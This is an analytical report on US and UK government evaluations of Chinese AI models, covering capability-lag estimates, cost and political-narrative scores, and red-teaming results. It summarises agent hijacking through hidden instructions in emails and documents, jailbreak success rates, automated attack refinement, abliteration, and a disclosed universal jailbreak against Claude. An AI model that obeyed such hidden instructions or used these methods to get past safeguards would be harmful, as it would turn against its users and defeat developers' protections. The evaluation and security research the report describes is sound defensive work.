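R1-0528, which the center called DeepSeek's most secure model, averages about 45% across the three rows, against just under 4% for GPT-5 and Opus 4. The center's headline that DeepSeek's model was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than "U.S. frontier models" comes from this comparison. But gpt-oss, the American model that people can also download, averages about 34%, so R1-0528 was only 1.3 times as likely as gpt-oss to follow them.

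These figures count attempts, including those that the simulated tools blocked. The center did not tailor its attacks to each model. In the January 2025 post, tailored attacks had worked far better than old ones, so the low rates for GPT-5 and Opus 4 do not show that those models would resist a determined attacker.

When the center sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American reference models responded to 8%. In its announcement, CAISI did not specify which American models the 8% figure covers. If gpt-oss was not among them, this comparison has the same weakness as the one on hijacking.

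**Party narratives.** As the AI Action Plan requested, the center tested how closely the models follow the line of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the center wrote 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, each with a list of party talking points. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of these talking points that its answers agree with.

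DeepSeek's V3.1 echoed 5% of misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models echoed 2% to 3%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The center summarized the test by saying that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as American ones. That ratio fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, but in English it is closer to two. V3.1's rates are also low in absolute terms, even in Chinese.

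Other scoring methods can make the same kind of behavior look much worse. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard tested five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, on false claims that Beijing promotes, and they failed to provide accurate information 60% of the time. That figure is the share of prompts the chatbots failed, whereas the center's is the share of possible talking points that a model repeated. The two tests also used different questions and models, so neither result refutes the other.

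**Cost.** The center reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but TechRepublic explains that the center measured the cost of whole runs, including retries and calls to software tools. V3.1 needed extra passes to finish its work, which offset much of its price advantage.

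This is a sensible way to measure cost because users pay for finished work. But the result depends on which American model the center chose, and the center acknowledged limits in how directly the two could be compared, according to Daily Security Review. The finding is also of little use to a company that runs V3.1 on its own computers, since it would pay for hardware and electricity instead of DeepSeek's prices.

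**Adoption.** Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about eleven times their earlier level. The center attributed the spread of Chinese models to the release of R1 that month. The percentage is large partly because the count began when DeepSeek was much less well known. A download also does not show that anyone used the model.

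### The secretary's words and the center's

In the announcement of the DeepSeek report, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went well beyond the findings. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI wrote in the same announcement that DeepSeek's models "lag behind" American ones and that their shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

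"Trailing far behind" is fair for V3.1's hacking scores but not for its knowledge scores. The claim about foreign AI in general has even less support, because the center had tested the security of only one foreign developer's models. Some readers made a similar generalization. Axios quoted a reaction in Congress that the evaluation confirmed "PRC [People's Republic of China] models are easier to subvert".

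In a March 2026 post about agent hijacking, CAISI described the result more exactly, as a comparison between DeepSeek's models and "leading U.S. models". Its announcements of the next three reports did not quote Lutnick. The title of the first announcement ended in "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", but the later titles simply named the model.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

CAISI concluded that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though only modestly better than V3.1. On two hacking tests, it matched V3.1's 40% on Cybench and scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, against 36.7% for V3.1. It also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems.

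The center repeated the party narratives test in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it scored about the same as R1-0528, the highest-scoring Chinese model the center had tested. Someone in the United States who uses the model in Chinese would therefore see much more of this behavior than an American business that uses it in English.

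The center had expanded its questions and talking points since September, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% therefore do not show that Chinese models became more than twice as slanted in three months.

The center called these results a measure of censorship, but censorship usually includes silence too. The test measures how often a model repeats the party's positions, so it may miss subjects the model avoids. For instance, a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would probably score zero under the published definition, because it repeats no talking point.

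The center found that few people were downloading the model. A month after its release, it had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing platform, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had at least roughly twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the Chinese model whose spread the center had described with concern in September.

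### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks of ability and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The report also contained the first finding on cost that favored a Chinese model. V4 Pro cost less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

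To choose the American model for this comparison, the center took the American models it had tested and removed those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. (A token is a short piece of text, and developers charge by the token.) Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. On the center's combined scale of overall ability, V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5.4 mini's 749, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

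The center then compared the models' costs on the tasks that both had solved, so a model could not look cheap by stopping early on hard ones. This comparison covered seven of its nine benchmarks. The center left out PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, because the cost method could not yet handle scores that are not simply right or wrong. It also left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, because the run with GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems.

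Prices help explain why the result varied between tasks:

| Developer's price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the developer has already stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro cost more than twice as much for new input but about a fifth as much for stored input. An agent usually rereads the record of its earlier steps each time it acts, so the price of stored input probably matters most on long tasks.

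This finding is the reverse of the one in 2025, but the center measured cost differently in the two years. In 2025 it gave an average over 13 benchmarks, and in 2026 it gave a range over seven and no average. The models on both sides had also changed. In a section heading in the 2026 report, the center claims that V4 Pro costs less than "other models of similar capability", although it compared V4 Pro with only one. Still, other evidence also suggests that Chinese models cost less. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a March 2026 paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Chinese developers charge far less than their global competitors for their high-end products.

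### GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered security for the first time since the DeepSeek report, using new tests. CAISI described the results as "mixed" and qualified several of its main conclusions with "probably".

The center had built a private test for agent hijacking called HijackEval, in which an agent works with made-up emails, calendars and documents. The attacker has four possible goals and can hide instructions in any of the three kinds of data. The center collected 31 attacks from public sources. For each model and each combination of goal and hiding place, it found the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and then measured how well that attack worked on another, to imitate an attacker who practices beforehand. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

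The center also used software that writes new attacks and refines them against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This evidence is weaker, because the center ran the software five times on a single combination of goal and hiding place. The center concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

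The results on hacking safeguards were mixed. The center tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage or evading security software. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When a jailbreak got an answer, it often contained less useful detail than the model gave without a jailbreak.

The center then tested the models on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test in which an agent must build a working attack on a fault in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The center counted how many steps each model took, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused.

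The two results are compatible, because security professionals also build attacks, to test defenses. The center inferred that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with an attack when the request lacks "overtly malicious framing". A criminal would therefore only have to leave out the reason for the request. However, GLM-5.2 was less capable than the American models at this kind of work. It earned 21.4% of the available points across all of ExploitBench, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. The center ran both American models without their developers' external filters for this comparison.

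In biology, the center used a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. The center graded whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check accuracy. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are looser than the American models', but not that it could help anyone make a weapon.

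In its summary, the center described all these safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, and it tested no altered models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it so that it stops refusing requests, a technique called *abliteration*. The tests therefore show what an unskilled person could get from the model by typing requests, and a more skilled person could get more.

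### Was the DeepSeek report fair?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the September 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes AI models with few or no safeguards, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his points are strong.

Hartford's best argument concerns the choice of models. The center did not test the open-weight models of Meta or the French company Mistral. Hartford argued that if it had, the weak safeguards would have looked like a general feature of open-weight models and not a fault of DeepSeek's. The center's own hijacking figures support him. The only downloadable American model in the test, gpt-oss, did almost as badly as DeepSeek's, but the center left it out of the headline figure. That figure compared DeepSeek's downloadable model with two that companies sell as a hosted service, where the developer can screen questions and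 answers on its own computers.

Hartford also accused the center of blurring two risks. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their data to China, but people who run the model on their own computers do not. He pointed out that the center had found no backdoors or spyware in the models. His criticism is a fair correction to the alarm that followed the report, but it does not undermine the test results, because the center ran the models itself rather than using DeepSeek's service. Running a model locally also does not prevent hijacking, since an agent on a company's own server can still send out passwords if it has access to email and obeys an attacker's hidden instructions.

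The center compared the cost of completed work and explained how it chose the American model, so he was wrong to complain that it had claimed a higher price per token and given no method.

The center never replied to Hartford by name, as far as its reports show, but its methods in 2026 dealt with several of his objections:

| Objection to the 2025 report | What the center did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It compared downloadable models with hosted ones | It explained how it ran each model, and kept the American developers' filters on for safeguard tests and off for ability tests |
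| It included too few open-weight models | It compared GLM-5.2 with other Chinese open-weight models, but the American models it listed for the security tests are all closed |
| It used private tests that nobody can check | It still used them, but described their size and scoring, and for V4 Pro it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results |
| It did not test American models for American bias | It has published no such test |

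The center also took more care to show Chinese models at their best. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to check for errors in its setup. It used a prompt from Z.ai when testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The center still keeps some tests private to guard against models having seen the answers, so outsiders have to trust its account of those results.

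The remaining weakness of the 2026 security comparisons is that they include no American open-weight model. GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than closed American models did, but without a model like gpt-oss in the test, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to GLM-5.2 being Chinese and how much to its weights being open.

### Subjects that dropped out

The center's five reports covered different subjects:

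| Subject | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks and safeguards | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Party narratives | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
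| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Hacking ability is the only subject that all five assessments cover, and the only one in the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. No assessment after December 2025 covers Chinese Communist Party narratives or adoption.

The center's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 omit the narratives test, which is surprising because the Action Plan had specifically called for evaluations of this kind. The plan let the center decide what to publish, and the reports give no reason for the omission. The center may have valued speed more and cut time-consuming tests that had no bearing on cyber or biological attacks. It may also have kept measuring political slant without publishing the results. The public has no official figure for political slant in any Chinese model released in 2026.

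The loss on adoption matters more, because tracking the use of foreign AI is one of the center's six duties and the use of Chinese models has become a larger concern. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their spread to low cost, freedom to customize and performance close to that of the best models. Its chairmen compared this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese companies whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought despite official warnings.

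Continuing the center's two published measurements would not have settled the committee's questions, because both relied on downloads, which do not show who runs a model or for what purpose. They also focused on individual developers. In March 2026, Luong found that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 versions derived by other people. The center has never published a model report on Qwen, and included one Qwen model only as a comparison in its censorship test of Kimi K2 Thinking.

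## How far behind are Chinese models, and how sound is the measure?

In its first two reports on Chinese models, CAISI, the US center, listed each model's benchmark scores and left readers to judge the gap. It first estimated the gap in months in May 2026, when it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. This *capability lag* is the number of months between a model's release and the earlier release of a leading model with the same measured ability.

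The figure depends on the statistical method, the tests the center ran and how it matched one model with another. Other estimates from 2026 put Chinese or open-weight models three to ten months behind, and much of the spread comes from the choice of tests.

### From test results to one score

The center adapted *item response theory*, a method psychologists developed for exams. Comparing the percentages of two students who sat different exams is unfair because one exam may be harder. Item response theory uses a record of who got which questions right to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The center treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, so it can place models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. For the May report it used results from 16 benchmarks, although it ran V4 Pro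 on only nine.

The center chose the simplest version of the method, which has one parameter for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower.

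Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the full table of successes and failures, which covered 35 models in the May report.

The center gave equal weight to each of five subjects (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a subject. Otherwise, SWE-Bench Verified, with 489 programming problems, would count for far more than a mathematics test with 30. But as a result, the three mathematics tests share a fifth of the weight, while ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test the center listed, appears to get a full fifth.

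Finally, the center converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. One unit of θ equals about 174 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

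### From a score to eight months

GPT-5.5 led the center's table with 1260 points, against V4 Pro's 800. Under the formula, the odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their scores. That difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. On any given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success should therefore be about 14 times V4 Pro's:

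| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

These chances apply to single tasks, not whole benchmarks. A benchmark usually includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither solves, so the models' average scores are closer together. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

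To express the 460-point gap in months, the center looked for an earlier American model with about the same score as V4 Pro, and found GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates GPT-5's release to 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, eight and a half months later, and the center called this "about 8 months".

The center also estimated the lag by drawing a trend line for each country. It counted a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. It plotted these models' scores by release date and fitted a straight line to each country's points by least squares. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the typical lag, which the center again put at roughly eight months. This estimate is not independent of the first, since both use the same scores.

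The center gave V4 Pro's score a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points but gave no margin for the eight-month lag. The lag is sensitive to the score, so a dispute over a few benchmarks can matter a great deal. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and came out less than three months before V4 Pro, so an extra 200 points could have cut V4 Pro's lag from eight months to about three.

### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate

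In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI again matched a Chinese model with earlier American ones. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber, for which CAISI fitted separate scores, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of just over four months.

Some of the apparent two-month narrowing of China's gap between May and July probably comes from a change in the center's tests. The center dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly, and added ExploitBench, which V4 Pro did not take. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have eight benchmarks in common in the July report, and their scores are within about two percentage points of each other on seven of them. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking challenges, where it scored 39% against V4 Pro's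 32%.

The UK institute, AISI, published its own estimate the same month, without using item response theory. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models on AISI's own hacking tests. It concludes that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

In the first part, the institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which were split into four levels of difficulty. A technical person without much security experience could solve the 18 easiest, and the eight hardest require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

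The second part used *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and stalled at step 11.

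The headline estimate of "4 to 7 months" describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4 Pro did worse. On "The Last Ones" it fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. The institute treated the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because it had fewer of them and partly because a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

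The claim that the gap narrowed is harder to check. The institute took the earlier figure of 6 to 10 months from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 and did not publish the results.

The finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 is the best supported of these. The US center and the UK institute both reached it, using different hacking tasks and methods of comparison. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month is less certain about cyber ability, because they had to estimate the model's overall cyber score from a single benchmark.

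The institute cared about the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Security teams can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download a model of similar ability with no enforceable safeguards. But the lag measures how long an open-weight model took to match an ability that closed models already had, and it does not predict how long the next match will take. The institute made this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose cyber abilities had jumped in April. GLM-5.2's four-month lag does not mean that an open-weight model would match them by August.

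### The dispute over the eight-month figure

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which covered the May report, said Chinese models were "losing ground". The center's text does not claim this. It describes an American lead of "roughly 8 months" as typical of the period it charted. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a post in a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) also read the center's chart as showing a widening gap. The chart may support that reading, but the lag measured for one model can't show a trend.

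The center wrote that the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's own claim was more modest than this suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which acknowledges that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". The disagreement is therefore between the center's eight months and DeepSeek's three to six.

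Brand and Lambert argued that three of the nine benchmarks explain most of the difference in scores. The center's table bears them out:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Their objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | Only the center can run it |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | V4 Pro attempted only some of the challenges |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | The scoring differs from public leaderboards |
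| The other six | 74–97% | 72–95% | None |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six but finished 199 points behind overall. If the center had run only those six, V4 Pro would probably have scored close to Opus 4.6, and its lag would have been about three months.

The three tests did not necessarily distort the result. On the other six, most scores for both models are above 90%, and a test that nearly every model passes does little to separate strong ones. Under the center's formula, the information that a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. That value is about 0.25 when the chance is 46% and 0.04 when it is 96%. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI services, found that five benchmarks for which it had results on individual questions were each least informative about the models at the top of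 their range. So although the center gave its five subjects equal weight, the harder tests provided most of the information for telling models apart, as they should.

The center's scoring method is unlikely to explain why V4 Pro trailed the American models on ARC-AGI-2, because it lowered their scores too. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, compares the center's scores with the official ones. The center gave Opus 4.6 63%, compared with an official score of about 69%, and GPT-5.5 79%, compared with 85%.

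A better objection to this test is that closed models may have been trained on its tasks. The center described ARC-AGI-2's tasks as "held-out and uncontaminated", meaning that models could not have been trained on them. But the test's organizers send the tasks to American companies' servers whenever they test a closed model, and the forum analysis points out that this carries some risk of a leak. Any leak would raise the closed models' scores and make the gap look larger. The center acknowledged that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

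The objection to the CTF-Archive-Diamond result holds in part. The center estimated V4 Pro's 32% score from a subset of the challenges, using item response theory to fill in the rest. This is a legitimate use of the method, which can handle gaps in the data, but it makes the result less precise. The center did not give the size of the subset and still had no full result for V4 Pro in July. The UK institute's 70 short tasks suggest that V4 Pro lags by five months in cyber, although its result on the simulated network was worse.

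The center has published only a short description of PortBench, its private test. But GLM-5.2's results show why it matters to keep test tasks out of training data. Z.ai claimed that the model performed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. On PortBench it scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May.

The center responded to the charge of picking tests mainly by saying that it had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance. It also gave every model the same agent software and computing limits. Fixing the set in advance rules out choosing tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but it doesn't show that the mix was good. A different but equally reasonable mix would have produced a different gap in months. The chart comparing the center's results with DeepSeek's is more selective than the center's overall score. Half of the chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek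 reported, and the other half shows those from the center's set on which V4 Pro lagged.

### What other measures found

The forum analysis is the best outside check on the center's use of private tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Its writers set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how many months after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each one. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone, at least since mid-2024.

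The writers attributed this to developers of open-weight models failing to remove test questions from their training data, tuning their models to do well on known tests, or both. They also acknowledged several weaknesses in their data. Researchers who want to keep a test private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. The center avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also made most of the decisions about which data points to include, though the writers overruled some.

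Epoch AI found a smaller gap, with the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and May 2026. Like the center, Epoch uses item response theory, but it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark rather than for each task, as its *Methodology* explains. It also used a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. The center's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 is closer to the stricter rule, so most of the difference between four months and eight may come from the definition of catching up.

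Epoch's other figure is consistent with the center's. Epoch found that the average gap in scores between open-weight and closed models was about the same size as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The center had placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and behind GPT-5.5, the leading model. Epoch also warned that its estimate in months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not release all their best models.

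| Estimate | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, four subjects | About 6 overall, about 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | V4 with the best models | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
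| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight with best closed models | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |

A lag of eight months is toward the high end of these estimates. It is well supported for Chinese models on hard tests that their developers could not prepare for, but it is probably too high for V4 Pro's abilities as a whole.

User rankings are a poor guide to the lag, though they show a much smaller gap. In late August 2026, the best Chinese model on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, was only 19 points behind the leader, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site. On an Elo scale, the leader would win about 53% of votes between the two. But Opus 4.6, by then more than six months old, was in second place, three points behind the leader. A ranking that hardly separates new models from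 old ones can't measure a lag in months. The site also warned that the votes reflect users' preferences and not ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the top three worldwide on a major benchmark, but a model can rank that high on one benchmark and still be six months behind across many.

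### Can one number describe the gap?

The center's formula gives each model a single ability score and predicts that a model with a higher score is more likely to succeed at every task. The V4 Pro results do not fit this well, since V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind it in rewriting programs. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that reworked Epoch's index, tried four separate abilities per model for a similar reason. Two weeks before the center's report came out, Lambert (2026) argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one "distance" hides which abilities are behind.

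This objection still holds, and the center has partly accepted it in practice. Its July report has separate scores for cyber, where GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter than overall. The cyber figure is more useful to a reader worried about hacking, and one choosing a model for programming would learn more from the PortBench score than from either lag.

The method also has less data per task than an exam board has per question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks often depart from the conditions of human testing. An exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, but the center had 35 models and well over a thousand tasks, so it had to estimate each task's difficulty from at most 35 results. This is a reason to prefer the center's one-parameter formula, since a more complex one would require estimating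 even more from the same results. In May the center promised a fuller account of its method, and the July report added a page on it.

Brand and Lambert's remaining objection is that the center used simple agent software and a fixed limit on computing, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools. Better tools might help Chinese models more, or American ones, and the two writers disagree about which. Brand thinks that open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind. In a summary of a post from mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the limits on computing changed both the measured abilities of agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move. In its study of open-weight models, however, the institute raised the limit twentyfold and found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same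 closed models. That is reassuring for cyber tests, but nobody has published a similar check on the center's programming tests.

The lag could also have changed since the summer. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The center has not published an overall lag for any model newer than GLM-5.2, so there is no official figure to check this forecast against.

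## What happened to US government findings on American models?

The US center kept testing American models after its renaming in June 2025 but has published no model report on any of them. Some of its findings became public through the models' developers, which choose what to disclose. In June 2026, President Trump set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The same month, the press reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports.

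### Testing continued, mostly out of sight

On 5 May 2026, the center announced agreements with three American developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the center's agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

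NIST did not name the models behind its count of more than 40 evaluations or say when the count began. It tied the count to agreements with developers, so the Chinese models are probably not included. The center may also have evaluated some models more than once. If the count includes the old institute's work in 2024, the two joint reports from that year are the only full public accounts of these evaluations. If it began in June 2025, no full account of any of them is public.

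The old institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST said the agreements aim to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public as an aim. NIST also did not describe the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may veto a report on its own model.

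Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do without refusals interfering. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that the center convenes. Lutnick's June 2025 instructions had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the center could not publish that work in full even with a company's consent.

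Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website in May without explanation. NIST's list of the center's news is consistent with this. It includes the 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the announcement of the agreements four days later. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that its testing had continued as before.

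### Flaws that the companies disclosed

The most specific public findings about American products date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with the US and UK institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarizes both posts.

OpenAI wrote that its work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities in its systems. An attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems that a user's AI agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's engineers first thought existing protections made the flaws useless. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent 50% of the time.

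That month the center also published its report on DeepSeek, in which agents running GPT-5 and Opus 4 followed hijackers' instructions about 4% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 50%, which is the success rate of one attack that researchers built against one company's product, because the center did not tailor its attacks in the DeepSeek evaluation. Still, someone who read only the DeepSeek report would not have learned that government testing had recently found a serious way to hijack an American agent.

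Anthropic gave government testers access to its Claude models at several stages of development, and to the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks. The testers found hidden-instruction attacks that got past Claude's protections, and a new *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request, which could evade the usual detection tools. Anthropic judged this flaw so serious that it redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. It is unclear from CyberScoop's summary whether American or British testers found the universal jailbreak.

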